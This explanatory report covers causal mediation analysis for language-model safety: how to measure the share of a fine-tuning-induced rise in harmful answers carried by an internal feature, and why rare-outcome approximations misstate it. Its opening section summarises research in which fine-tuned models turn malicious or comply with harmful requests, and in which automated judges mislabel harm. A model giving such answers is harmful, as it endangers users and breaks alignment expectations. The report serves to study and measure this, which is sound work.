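# How much of a change in a model's harmful-output rate runs through an internal mechanism, and when rare-outcome formulas misstate the share

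## What it means for an internal mechanism to carry part of an effect

Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Epidemiologists use it to estimate, for example, how much of the heart benefit of quitting smoking comes from lower blood pressure. Researchers now ask the same kind of question about the internal mechanisms of language models.

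In a typical case, someone fine-tunes a model, which means training it a little further on new data, and the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers more often than the original did. A researcher compares the internals of the two models and reports that most of the rise "goes through" one internal feature. Taken literally, that is a claim about a fraction whose denominator is the rise in the harmful-output rate. The numerator is harder to define, and statisticians studying disease worked out possible definitions in the 1990s.

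### The feature and the label

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for sarcasm, the more strongly it represents sarcasm. An internal representation can serve as a mediator once a researcher can express it as a number, such as whether a feature is on or off, or how far an activation lies along a direction.

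Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI give a real example in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. They selected 1,000 directions by how much more strongly each was active after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations. A direction they named the "toxic persona" was "particularly effective in mediating emergent misalignment". Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them.

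This is good evidence that the feature can move the rate, but it doesn't show what share of the effect the feature carries. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from about zero to at most 35%, while steering a single feature in the benignly tuned version raised it to 62%. Dividing 62 by 35 would give the feature a 177% share, which makes no sense. Steering can push a feature well past the point where fine-tuning leaves it, and a share should count only the movement that fine-tuning caused. The size of that movement doesn't establish the share either, since Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how far a feature had shifted and how well steering with it worked.

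Reading a representation is even weaker evidence that the model uses it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations, and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every model, including those that complied with most harmful requests. The behaviour had changed even though the information was still there, so a probe shows, in the paper's words, "what the model's states carry, not what the model uses."

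The outcome needs the same scrutiny. When there are thousands of responses, a program usually labels each one as harmful or not, or as refused or not. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model. About half used trained safety classifiers and nearly half used another language model as a judge. Fourteen searched for refusal phrases and thirteen used human annotators, often alongside another method. Twenty-three did not define harm.

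The measured rate of harmful output depends on the choice of evaluator. When Wan and colleagues ran eight of these evaluators over the same 1,040 responses, a human reader counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as harmful, while the automated rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Phrase matching counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, including an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. Counting only the top score on the judge's 1-to-5 scale, instead of scores of 3 and up, cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3% with the scores themselves unchanged.

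How much labelling error to expect depends on the prompts. On plain harmful requests, Cao and colleagues' two language-model judges agreed about compliance for 98.7% of the answers from the main type of fine-tune. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges matched the main one on 85% to 91% of compliance labels and 94% to 95% of refusal labels. Judges appear much less reliable under adversarial attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares them with 6,442 human-verified samples and reports that, on average, they do only slightly better than chance. Even judges that agree can be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. A mediated share is always a share of the change in *labelled* harm, so if a feature makes answers sound sinister and the judge labels them harmful because of their tone, the share includes that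 error.

A fall in the refusal rate need not mean an equal rise in harmful answers, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. Cao and colleagues had separate labels for deflection (a lecture, or a safe alternative without the help requested) and for incoherent text.

### Why the rates are so often high

Epidemiologists usually study diseases that few people get, and much of their standard toolkit was developed for such rare outcomes. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, gives 10% as the usual cutoff for calling an outcome rare. Harmful-output rates in tests of fine-tuned models often exceed that cutoff. Cao and colleagues started with aligned models that complied with between 0.7% and 24.3% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate by at least ten percentage points in 84 of their 138 fine-tunes, to between 11% and 92%. Guo, Chen and colleagues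 (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised rates from near 0% to as high as 85.7%.

The prompts explain much of this. Researchers draw them from benchmarks of harmful requests or, in the misalignment studies, choose questions that might bring out bad behaviour ("If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?"). Harmful answers are presumably much rarer in ordinary traffic, but people compute shares from the tests. Even a low starting rate isn't enough to justify the rare-outcome approximation, because the outcome must also stay improbable after the intervention.

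### Splitting the effect

X is the intervention (1 if the model has been fine-tuned, 0 if not), M is the mediator, and Y is the label (1 if harmful, 0 if not). For a given prompt, M(0) is the value the feature would take in the original model, and M(1) is the value it would take in the fine-tuned one. Y(x, m) is the label the response would get with the intervention set to x and the feature forced to m. These are potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

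The whole theory depends on nested notation. Y(1, M(0)) is the label from the fine-tuned model with the feature held at the value it would have had in the original model. Y(1, M(1)) is the label from the fine-tuned model left alone. E[ ] denotes an average over prompts, which turns each label into a rate.

| Quantity | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Fine-tune, and let the feature respond as it would |
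| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | Fine-tune, but hold the feature at its old value |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | In the fine-tuned model, move the feature from its old value to its new one |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | In the original model, make the same movement |

The natural direct and natural indirect effects sum to the total effect because the term E[Y(1, M(0))] cancels. The total can also be split into the pure indirect effect and a direct effect measured at the feature's new value. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, first posed the problem in this form, and Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace both splits back to that paper. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*,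 added the word "natural" and conditions under which the effects can be identified from data.

The older idea of a controlled direct effect measures what an intervention still does when the mediator is fixed at a single value for every case. Indirect effects have no counterpart to this, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct path while leaving the indirect path open. Pearl got around this by letting each case keep the mediator value it would naturally have had.

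Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only if aspirin is present. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Then the natural indirect effect is the entire cure, since adding aspirin to the drug makes the drug work, while the pure indirect effect is zero, since aspirin has no effect without the drug. The difference between these two indirect effects is the mediated interaction, which measures how much the mediator's effect depends on the rest of the intervention and here equals the entire cure.

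Papers name these effects differently, so two papers can correctly report different numbers for "the indirect effect" of the same feature. Pearl's "indirect effect" is the *pure* indirect effect in the table. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which applies these definitions to the components of language models, notes the conflict and uses the same convention as this report. That convention comes from Robins and Greenland by way of VanderWeele.

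The mediated share is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion* (Cheng, Spiegelman and Li, 2021) applies a function g to each rate before subtracting to get these effects. If g leaves the rates unchanged, the effects are in percentage points. If g converts the rates to log-odds, the same rates generally give a different share, so a share is incomplete without its scale.

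The share of an effect that runs through a mechanism lies between 0 and 100% only when the direct and indirect effects point the same way. Pearl cites a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while preventing some of it by preventing pregnancies. If the direct effect were +10 points and the indirect effect −8, the total would be +2 and the indirect share would be −400%.

### Odds and log-odds

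The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1−p). A 20% chance has odds of 0.25, and a 50% chance has odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit. It is 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below that and positive above, and has no upper or lower limit.

The logit is useful because it has no upper or lower limit. A straight-line model for a probability will predict impossible values, such as 104%, if extended far enough. Logistic regression instead fits the straight line to the log-odds, as in logit P(Y=1) = a + b·X + c·M, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. If a variable's coefficient is 1, each one-unit increase in that variable multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, whatever the starting odds.

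The same change in log-odds can move a probability by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on where it starts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 1% probability to 2.7% and a 50% probability to 73%.

### What has to be true before data can reveal the split

Two of the four averages in the table, E[Y(0, M(0))] and E[Y(1, M(1))], are rates we can measure by running the two models. Each of the other two combines one model with the other model's feature values. Getting those two from ordinary records of X, M and Y requires several assumptions.

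The first is consistency, meaning that the feature values and labels recorded from a fine-tuned model are the ones M(1) and Y(1) stand for. This requires the intervention to be one definite thing. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, and the harmful rates differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as many as 26. "Fine-tuned on this dataset" may therefore be too loose a description of X.

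The next condition, positivity, requires that for every kind of prompt, each combination of intervention and mediator value have some chance of occurring (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026, *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*). If the feature never comes on in the original model for a certain kind of prompt, we can't learn from that model's records what the feature would do on those prompts.

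There must also be no confounding, that is, no unmeasured common cause behind any of the three links (intervention to outcome, intervention to mediator, mediator to outcome). Running the same prompts through both models rules out confounding in the first two links but not in the third, where analyses most often go wrong. VanderWeele describes a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in which the treated patients also took more antidepressants. A simple regression on the trial data makes antidepressants appear to *worsen* depression, almost certainly because they were not assigned at random and the people taking them were in harder circumstances. Similarly, a request for a cruel joke may switch on a sarcasm feature and also draw a harmful answer for reasons unrelated to the feature.

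VanderWeele adds that the intervention must not itself affect any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. This is hard to believe for a language model, because fine-tuning changes many things at once, and some of them affect both the feature and the final answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the architecture guarantees the problem, because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so earlier computations can always bypass the component chosen as the mediator.

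Nabi and Benkeser call the last assumption the most controversial. It requires Y(1, m), the label a prompt would get from the fine-tuned model with the feature set to m, to be statistically independent of M(0), the feature's value in the original model, among prompts alike in whatever the analyst has measured. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because the two quantities belong to situations that never occur together, just as a person can't be both treated and untreated. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure it.

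Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give an example in which this assumption fails even though the others hold. The question is how much knee-replacement surgery improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. Suppose a gene slows walking by damaging the natural joint, which doesn't affect people with an artificial one, and also causes bad surgical scars, which only people who had surgery can get. Among the untreated, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed, while among the treated it affects quality of life but not walking speed. It therefore confounds nothing in either group, and no check within a group will find it. But it links the walking speed a person would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it, which biases the standard estimate of how much of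 the effect runs through walking speed.

One way to avoid the assumption is to report bounds. Suppose half of all prompts would have the feature off in the original model, and half would get a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model with the feature off. If these conditions are independent, both hold for 25% of prompts. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anything from 0% to 50%. Carrying these limits through the calculation gives a range for each effect, often a wide one.

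Another way is to define the effects differently, replacing each prompt's own M(0) with a random draw from the distribution of feature values in the original model. Nabi and Benkeser explain that these interventional effects need no cross-world assumption. However, they describe what would happen if somebody swapped one distribution of feature values for another, which may not be how the fine-tuning produced its effect on any given prompt.

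A researcher can run the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same prompt, then produce the mixed case directly with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Someone who has only logged outputs must estimate the mixed case, as an epidemiologist does with patients.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and all the assumptions above hold by construction. Fine-tuning raises the chance that a feature is on from 10% to 60%. The chance of a harmful answer follows a logistic model:

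logit P(harmful) = −1 + 1·X + 3·M

With the feature off, the original model gives a harmful answer 26.9% of the time (log-odds −1) and the fine-tuned model does so 50.0% of the time (log-odds 0). With the feature on, the rates are 88.1% (log-odds 2) for the original model and 95.3% (log-odds 3) for the fine-tuned model.

To get an overall rate, average the "off" and "on" figures for one model, weighted by how often the feature is off and on. Under the assumptions above, the weights may come from the other model, a result known as the mediation formula:

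E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σₘ P(Y=1 | X=x, M=m) · P(M=m | X=x′)

For the fine-tuned model with the old feature values, the weighted average is 0.9 × 50.0% + 0.1 × 95.3% = 54.5%. The other three are calculated the same way.

| | Feature as in the original model (on 10%) | Feature as after fine-tuning (on 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.0% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 54.5% | 77.2% |

The total effect, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, is 44.1 points (taking differences before rounding). The natural direct effect, down the left-hand column, is 21.5 points, and the natural indirect effect, along the bottom row, is the other 22.6. On the rate scale, the feature therefore carries 51.3% of the rise in harmful answers.

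## Where the rare-outcome formulas come from and why they fail

The worked example gives a different share on the log-odds scale, which epidemiologists use more often because logistic regression coefficients are on that scale. The three rates needed for the calculation, 33.0%, 54.5% and 77.2%, have log-odds of −0.708, 0.182 and 1.217. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.889, the natural indirect effect is 1.036, and the feature's share of the total is 53.8%.

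That calculation works no matter how common harmful answers are. But a widely used set of formulas computes the effects directly from the regression coefficients, and it gives 59.3% for the same example. The results differ because the formulas rely on an approximation designed for rare diseases.

### Swapping the logistic curve for an exponential

Mediation analysis by regression is simple when the outcome is a quantity such as blood pressure. One regression predicts the mediator, with a coefficient g1 for the intervention. Another predicts the outcome, with coefficients b1 for the intervention and b2 for the mediator. If the outcome regression has no interaction between the intervention and the mediator, the direct effect is b1 and the indirect effect is the product b2·g1.

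In *Odds Ratios for Mediation Analysis for a Dichotomous Outcome* (2010), VanderWeele and Vansteelandt worked out when a similar result holds for a yes-or-no outcome and a logistic regression. In *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation* (2013), Valeri and VanderWeele extended the result to yes-or-no mediators and supplied macros for the statistics packages SAS and SPSS.

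The derivation relies on the logistic curve being nearly exponential when the probability is small. If L is the log-odds of an outcome, its probability is p = e^L / (1 + e^L). When p is small, e^L is small too, so the denominator is close to 1 and p is close to e^L. This means logit p, which is L, is close to log p. At a probability of 1%, the logit is −4.60 and the log is −4.61. At 10% they are −2.20 and −2.30, which is still fairly close. At 50% they are 0 and −0.69, and above 50% e^L is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. At the highest log-odds in the running example, which is 3, the probability of harm is 95.3%, but the approximation gives e³, or about 2,009%.

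Exponentials are attractive because they turn sums into products. Suppose the feature is either on or off, and write b0 for the regression's intercept. The average rate, with the intervention at x and the feature distributed as it would be under x′, becomes

E[Y(x, M(x′))] ≈ e^(b0 + b1·x) × [P(M=0 | X=x′) + e^b2 · P(M=1 | X=x′)]

The intervention's own contribution has moved outside the average. Applying the intervention while holding the feature's distribution fixed therefore multiplies the rate by e^b1, whatever that distribution is. Shifting the feature's distribution multiplies the rate by the ratio of two brackets. If k0 and k1 are the odds that the feature is on before and after the intervention, the logarithms of these two multipliers are:

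Approximate direct effect = b1

Approximate indirect effect = log[ (1+k0)(1+e^b2·k1) / ((1+k1)(1+e^b2·k0)) ]

Strictly, these are logarithms of risk ratios (one rate divided by another), but the target was an odds ratio. Samoilenko and Lefebvre (2021), in *Parametric Regression-Based Causal Mediation Analysis of Binary Outcomes and Binary Mediators*, point out that the derivation therefore relies on rarity twice, first to replace the logistic curve with an exponential and then to treat an odds ratio as a risk ratio.

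In the running example, b1 is 1 and b2 is 3. The feature is on for 10% of prompts before fine-tuning and 60% after, so k0 is 0.111 and k1 is 1.5. The approximate indirect effect is log(34.59 / 8.08), or 1.454.

| | Exact | Approximate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | 0.889 | 1.000 | 12% |
| Natural indirect effect | 1.036 | 1.454 | 40% |
| Total effect | 1.925 | 2.454 | 28% |
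| Mediated share | 53.8% | 59.3% | |

The approximation overstates both effects. The share is wrong because it overstates one of them much more than the other.

Cheng and colleagues give the formula correctly in their text, but their summary table shows the formula for a continuous outcome, which is b2 times the change in the feature's probability.

### What the exact formula does differently

The odds of harm in a mixed group are a weighted average of the odds in its parts, but the weights differ from each part's share of the group. In the fine-tuned model, the odds of a harmful answer are 1 with the feature off and 20.1 with it on. The feature is on for 60% of prompts, and weighting by that share gives average odds of 12.45. But the model's actual harmful rate is 77.2%, which is odds of 3.38.

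The right weights are the feature's frequencies among the *harmless* answers. Odds are harmful answers divided by harmless ones, so each part of the group counts in proportion to its share of the harmless answers. The feature is on for 60% of prompts, but only 4.7% of the answers to those prompts are harmless, so they make up 12.5% of all harmless answers. Weighting by 12.5% gives 3.38.

If harm is rare under every condition, nearly all answers are harmless, so the two sets of weights are nearly equal and the approximation is accurate. When harm is common, the approximation gives far too much weight to the prompts on which the feature is on.

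Doretti, Raggi and Stanghellini (2018), in *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome*, put the correct average into a formula. For a model without interaction, define

A(x, x′) = [e^b2·k(x′)·(1 + e^(b0+b1·x)) + 1 + e^(b0+b1·x+b2)] / [k(x′)·(1 + e^(b0+b1·x)) + 1 + e^(b0+b1·x+b2)]

where k(x′) is k0 or k1. A(x, x′) is the factor by which the feature, distributed as it would be under x′, raises the odds of harm above their feature-off level. The effects are then:

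Natural direct effect = b1 + log[A(1,0) / A(0,0)]

Natural indirect effect = log[A(1,1) / A(1,0)]

In the running example, A(0,0) is 1.340, A(1,0) is 1.199 and A(1,1) is 3.377, which gives 0.889 and 1.036 again. As the four terms of the form e^(b0+…) shrink towards zero, the expressions converge to the approximate ones.

Samoilenko and Lefebvre get the same numbers more simply by averaging the rates with the mediation formula and converting to odds only at the end. These averages can also be used to compute effects on other scales.

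"Exact" means only that the formula adds no approximation after the regressions. It still gives a wrong answer if the regressions are wrong or an unmeasured common cause links the feature to the label. With a yes-or-no intervention and mediator and no other variables, an outcome model with an interaction term removes the first problem, because it can reproduce any four rates.

The exact formula also shows a mediated interaction that the approximation hides. When the outcome model has no interaction term, the approximate natural and pure indirect effects are both 1.454, but the exact ones are 1.036 and 1.266. Doretti and colleagues note that for a yes-or-no outcome, the two effects are equal without an interaction coefficient only if the outcome is rare or the model is log-linear. A zero coefficient on the product of X and M therefore does not show that the feature has the same effect in both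 models.

A common outcome doesn't always mean a large error. Doretti and colleagues applied their formula to an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina that randomly allocated small loans to 995 people whom banks considered too risky. The outcome was having at least one new credit line 14 months later, and the proposed mediator was owning a business. The outcome was common, with a rate ranging from 24% for people with neither the loan nor a business to 84% for people with both. The exact indirect effect was an odds ratio of 1.059, and putting their coefficients into the approximate formula gives 1.054. The two are close because the loan barely changed business ownership, which in turn only modestly affected later credit. The error was larger for the direct effect, with an exact odds ratio of about 6.7 and an approximate one of about 7.4. The approximation is worst when the mediator strongly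 affects the outcome, and researchers usually report mediators of that kind.

### Odds ratios that do not average

In the running example, fine-tuning directly raises the log-odds of harm by 1, whether the feature is on or off. But when the feature is on for 10% of prompts in both models, fine-tuning raises the overall log-odds by only 0.889, which is less than the effect in either group.

The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in every part of it, even when all the parts have the same odds ratio. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility, and it appears here without confounding or any change in the feature. Differences in rates don't have this property. Fine-tuning adds 23.1 points with the feature off and 7.2 points with it on, and the average weighted 90 to 10 is 21.5 points, which is exactly the natural direct effect on the rate scale.

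The cause is that the logistic curve flattens as probabilities approach 1. In the original model, the 10% of prompts with the feature on already get harmful answers 88.1% of the time, so raising their log-odds by 1 can add few more. The overall rate therefore rises less than it would if all the prompts had started at the same probability. With an exponential, a step of 1 multiplies every probability by the same factor, so the average rises by that factor too. This is why replacing the logistic curve with an exponential made the algebra easy, but the replacement fails once some of the probabilities approach 1.

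Non-collapsibility distorts another common shortcut, the difference method, even more. An analyst fits the outcome regression without the mediator, then with it, and takes the drop in the intervention's coefficient as the indirect effect. In the running example, the coefficient falls from 1.925 to 1, a share of 48.0%. Suppose instead that fine-tuning left the feature unchanged, so that it stayed on for 10% of prompts. The coefficient would be 0.889 without the feature in the regression and 1 with it, so the difference method would give a share of −12.5%. The exact and approximate formulas both correctly give zero.

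Valeri and VanderWeele explain that when the outcome is common, the coefficients from regressions with and without the mediator aren't directly comparable, and they recommend a log-linear model instead. This model fits a straight line to log p, which makes the formulas above exact for risk ratios. But the line can go past a probability of 1, and the fitting procedure often fails when outcomes are common. When Samoilenko and Lefebvre fitted a log-binomial model, which is closely related, to simulated data with a common outcome and two background variables, it failed to converge in 77.6% of samples.

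### Relabelling as a check

Analysts can code a yes-or-no outcome either way, counting harmful answers or non-harmful ones, refusals or non-refusals. The choice adds no information, so it should not change how much of the effect runs through a feature.

The exact share passes this test. The log-odds of "not harmful" are the log-odds of "harmful" with the sign reversed, so both effects change sign and their ratio stays at 53.8%.

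The approximate share fails this test. Recoding the running example changes b1 to −1 and b2 to −3 and leaves k0 and k1 unchanged. The approximate indirect effect becomes −0.744 and the direct effect becomes −1, so the share is 42.7%, whereas the same formula gave 59.3% on the same data before recoding.

The logistic curve is symmetric, but the exponential that replaces it fits the bottom of the curve well and misses the top completely. Recoding the outcome turns the curve upside down, so the exponential then fits what used to be the top.

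The intercept b0 shows what the two numbers mean. It sets how common harm is, and it appears nowhere in the approximate formula. With b1, b2, k0 and k1 unchanged, the formula therefore returns 59.3% whether harmful answers are one in a million or nearly universal. The exact share does depend on the intercept:

| Intercept b0 | Harmful rate, original to fine-tuned | Exact share | Approximate share |
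|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.7% to 7.4% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| −1 (running example) | 33.0% to 77.2% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| +3 | 95.7% to 99.2% | 43.0% | 59.3% |

The exact share approaches 59.3% as the rate of harmful output approaches zero, and 42.7% as it approaches 100%. Each coding gives the right answer at one of these extremes, but the running example lies between them.

A gap between the codings shows that the result depends on rarity, but it does not prove that the original coding is wrong. If harmful answers are rare, the original approximation is fine, and the recoded one is bad because "not harmful" is then very common. The analyst therefore has to check whether either label is rare enough, which needs only the published coefficients and the odds that the mediator is on.

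### When the mediator is continuous

Many internal quantities are not simply on or off. If the mediator is an activation's position along a direction, the usual model gives it a normal distribution with mean g0 + g1·X and variance σ². The average of e^(b2·M) over a normal distribution also has a simple form, e^(b2·mean + b2²σ²/2). The variance term is the same before and after the intervention, so it cancels from the ratio. What remains is the old product formula:

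Approximate share = b2·g1 / (b2·g1 + b1)

With a common outcome, this approximation gets the effects wrong too. But it can get the share nearly right, because the errors in the numerator and denominator almost cancel.

The argument uses the probit curve Φ, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. After rescaling, it is very close to the logistic curve, so a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of about Φ(L/1.6). Gaynor, Schwartz and Lin (2018) used this relationship in *Mediation analysis for common binary outcomes* to derive formulas that don't require the outcome to be rare.

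The probit curve is useful here because of how normal variables add up. One can picture each answer as harmful when some normally distributed noise falls below a threshold, and the threshold moves with the mediator. If the mediator is normal as well, averaging over it amounts to adding more normal noise. The sum is still normal with a wider spread, so the averaged curve is the same curve stretched sideways. In terms of log-odds:

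logit E[Y(x, M(x′))] ≈ [b0 + b1·x + b2·(g0 + g1·x′)] / D, where D = √(1 + b2²σ²/1.6²)

The direct effect is therefore about b1/D and the indirect effect about b2·g1/D. Both shrink by the same factor, which cancels from the share.

With b1 = 1, b2 = 1.5, g1 = 1 and σ² = 1, the approximation gives a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 1.5 and a share of 60%. D is 1.37, so the approximate direct and indirect effects are both about 37% too large, and the share stays near 60%.

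The probit argument is itself an approximation. Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini (2023), in *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models*, derive the same kind of common factor by matching variances, which gives 1.30 in this case. Numerical integration of the logistic model gives exact values. With b0 = −1 and g0 = 0, the harmful rate rises from 32.9% to 74.6%. The rare-outcome approximation overstates the direct effect by 41% and the indirect effect by 39%, and the exact share is 60.2%.

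The errors cancel less completely when the rates are lower but not yet rare. With b0 = −4, the harmful rate rises from 4.4% to 25.4%, and the approximation overstates the direct effect by 18% and the indirect effect by 29%. The exact share is 57.9%, still only two points from the approximate one. Cheng and colleagues found that the probit formula for the indirect effect becomes badly biased when the baseline rate is below 10% or above 80%. They evaluate the averages numerically instead, which a computer can do easily.

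Swapping the two outcome labels can't reveal any of these errors. The swap reverses the signs of b1 and b2, so the product formula returns the same share as before. A continuous-mediator analysis therefore passes this check even when it overstates both effects by 40%.

The cancellation also requires the mediator to be roughly normally distributed, which internal features may not be. A sparse-autoencoder feature is usually zero and occasionally positive, so it is much more like the on-off feature than a normal variable. For the on-off feature, the approximation overstated one effect by 12% and the other by 40%.

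The variance must stay constant, because D depends on it. Suppose the fine-tuned model's log-odds of harm are −2 + 1.5·M, and fine-tuning raises the standard deviation of M from 1 to 2 while leaving its mean at zero. Since g1 is zero, the product formula gives the feature no share, but the wider spread alone raises the harmful rate from 19.0% to 28.3%. The formula would fail here even if the outcome were rare, because the original derivation also relied on equal variances.

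The intervention and the mediator must not interact. Gasparin and colleagues show that with an interaction, the scaling factor D differs between the treated and untreated groups, so it no longer cancels. In a model comparison, an interaction would mean that moving one unit along the direction changes the log-odds of harm more in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Fine-tuning could easily cause this, since it also changes the layers that take the activation as input.

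The product b2·g1 is useful for testing whether there is an indirect effect, even where it is a poor measure of that effect's size. Valeri and VanderWeele explain that, if the regressions are correctly specified and the no-confounding conditions hold, a non-zero product means that the intervention changes the mediator and the mediator changes the outcome.

### Where the outcome has to be rare

The derivation replaces the logistic curve with an exponential separately for each combination of intervention and mediator, so the outcome has to be rare in every group. Researchers commonly justify the approximation by checking the outcome's overall rate, which is not sufficient.

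An invented example shows how a low overall rate can mislead. Suppose the log-odds of harm are −5 + 0.5·X + 5·M, and fine-tuning raises the feature's frequency from 1% to 5%. The overall harmful rate rises from 1.2% to 4.2%, which is below the usual 10% cutoff and not far above the 2% that Cheng and colleagues report some authors using. But when the feature is on, the original model gives harmful answers 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model 62%. The approximate indirect effect is 1.219, a third higher than the exact value of 0.913. The approximation also happens to overstate the direct effect by 28%, so the two errors mostly cancel in the share, which comes out at 70.9% instead of 70.0%.

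Epidemiologists argued over this point in 2018 and 2019. Samoilenko and Lefebvre recount that they and Lucie Blais had simulated data resembling birth records, with an outcome that was rare overall but not within the groups formed by exposure and mediator. The approximate odds ratios were biased, but the exact ones were not. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ananth replied that their formulas are valid only if the outcome is rare within groups defined by the covariates, including the mediator.

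Samoilenko and Lefebvre answer that requiring this is questionable when the mediator is strongly associated with the outcome. Their objection is reasonable, because a feature that matters a great deal makes harm likely when it is present, so the condition tends to fail for the features most worth studying.

*Point*, a short article by Samoilenko and Lefebvre in the same exchange, examined a separate problem. Ananth and VanderWeele had published risk-ratio formulas in 2011 alongside a log-binomial model for the mediator, but the formulas belong to a logistic model for the mediator. Whether the difference is negligible depends on how rare the mediator is, so a rare outcome does not make the mistake safe to ignore.

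Doretti and colleagues showed that some of the effects don't require the full condition. The natural indirect effect compares two situations that both have the intervention applied, so it doesn't depend on the original model's outcome rates. The outcome only has to be rare in the fine-tuned model, both with the feature off and with it on. For the pure indirect effect, it only has to be rare in the original model. Each direct effect requires rarity in all four groups.

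This is of limited help for language models. The formula for the natural indirect effect requires harmful outputs to be rare in the fine-tuned model, but they are most common there when fine-tuning raises the harmful rate. The pure indirect effect depends on the original model instead, and aligned models often start with low harmful rates. However, it also depends on the original model's harmful rate with the feature on, which is 88.1% in the running example. Calculating the mediated share requires the total effect too, so harmful outputs must be rare in all four groups.

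Rarity also matters when analysts choose records by outcome, for instance by keeping every harmful answer and only a sample of the harmless ones. Epidemiologists call this a case–control design. Valeri and VanderWeele advise fitting the mediator regression to the harmless records alone, because these resemble the whole population when the outcome is rare. The resemblance fails when the outcome is common. In the running example, the feature is on for 60% of the fine-tuned model's prompts but only 12.5% of its harmless answers. In *Mediation analysis with case–control sampling*, Doretti, Genbäck and Stanghellini derive a correction that does not need a rare outcome, provided the analyst knows the outcome's true rate from another source.

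### Why researchers still use the approximation

There is now little reason to use the approximation for a single on-off mediator. The exact formula uses the same coefficients plus the intercept, and a spreadsheet can calculate it.

In *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, Kundu, Chen and Song (2026) study chains in which each mediator affects the next. With a logistic outcome model, the required average has no closed form even for one continuous mediator. They consider a probit approach but judge that it "introduces substantial complexity and technical difficulties", so they assume a rare outcome instead. Under that assumption, the effects reduce to products of coefficients, as in the 2010 formulas.

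In the same paper, Kundu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a probit outcome model, for which they derive an exact closed form for the average over a whole chain of normal mediators at any outcome rate. Logistic regression is a convention, so an analyst with common outcomes and roughly normal mediators can fit a probit model instead.

Applied researchers also use the formulas in settings they were not derived for. *The role of comorbidities in the associations between air pollution and Alzheimer's*, a study of the American Medicare population, uses the approximate formula for an on-off mediator with coefficients from Cox models, which describe how quickly events happen and have no intercept. The researchers therefore set the mediator model's intercept to zero, but the formula requires the actual odds that the mediator is present, which depend on the intercept. In the running example,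 the same substitution would change k0 from 0.111 to 1 and k1 from 1.5 to 13.5, and the approximate share would fall from 59.3% to 36.6%. This error would remain however rare the outcome was.

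## Why one set of rates gives several different shares

In the running example, replacing the rare-outcome approximation with the exact formula corrects the feature's share from 59.3% to 53.8%. That is its share of the change in log-odds. Its share of the rise in the rate of harmful answers is 51.3%. The two shares measure different things, so a better log-odds formula would not make them equal.

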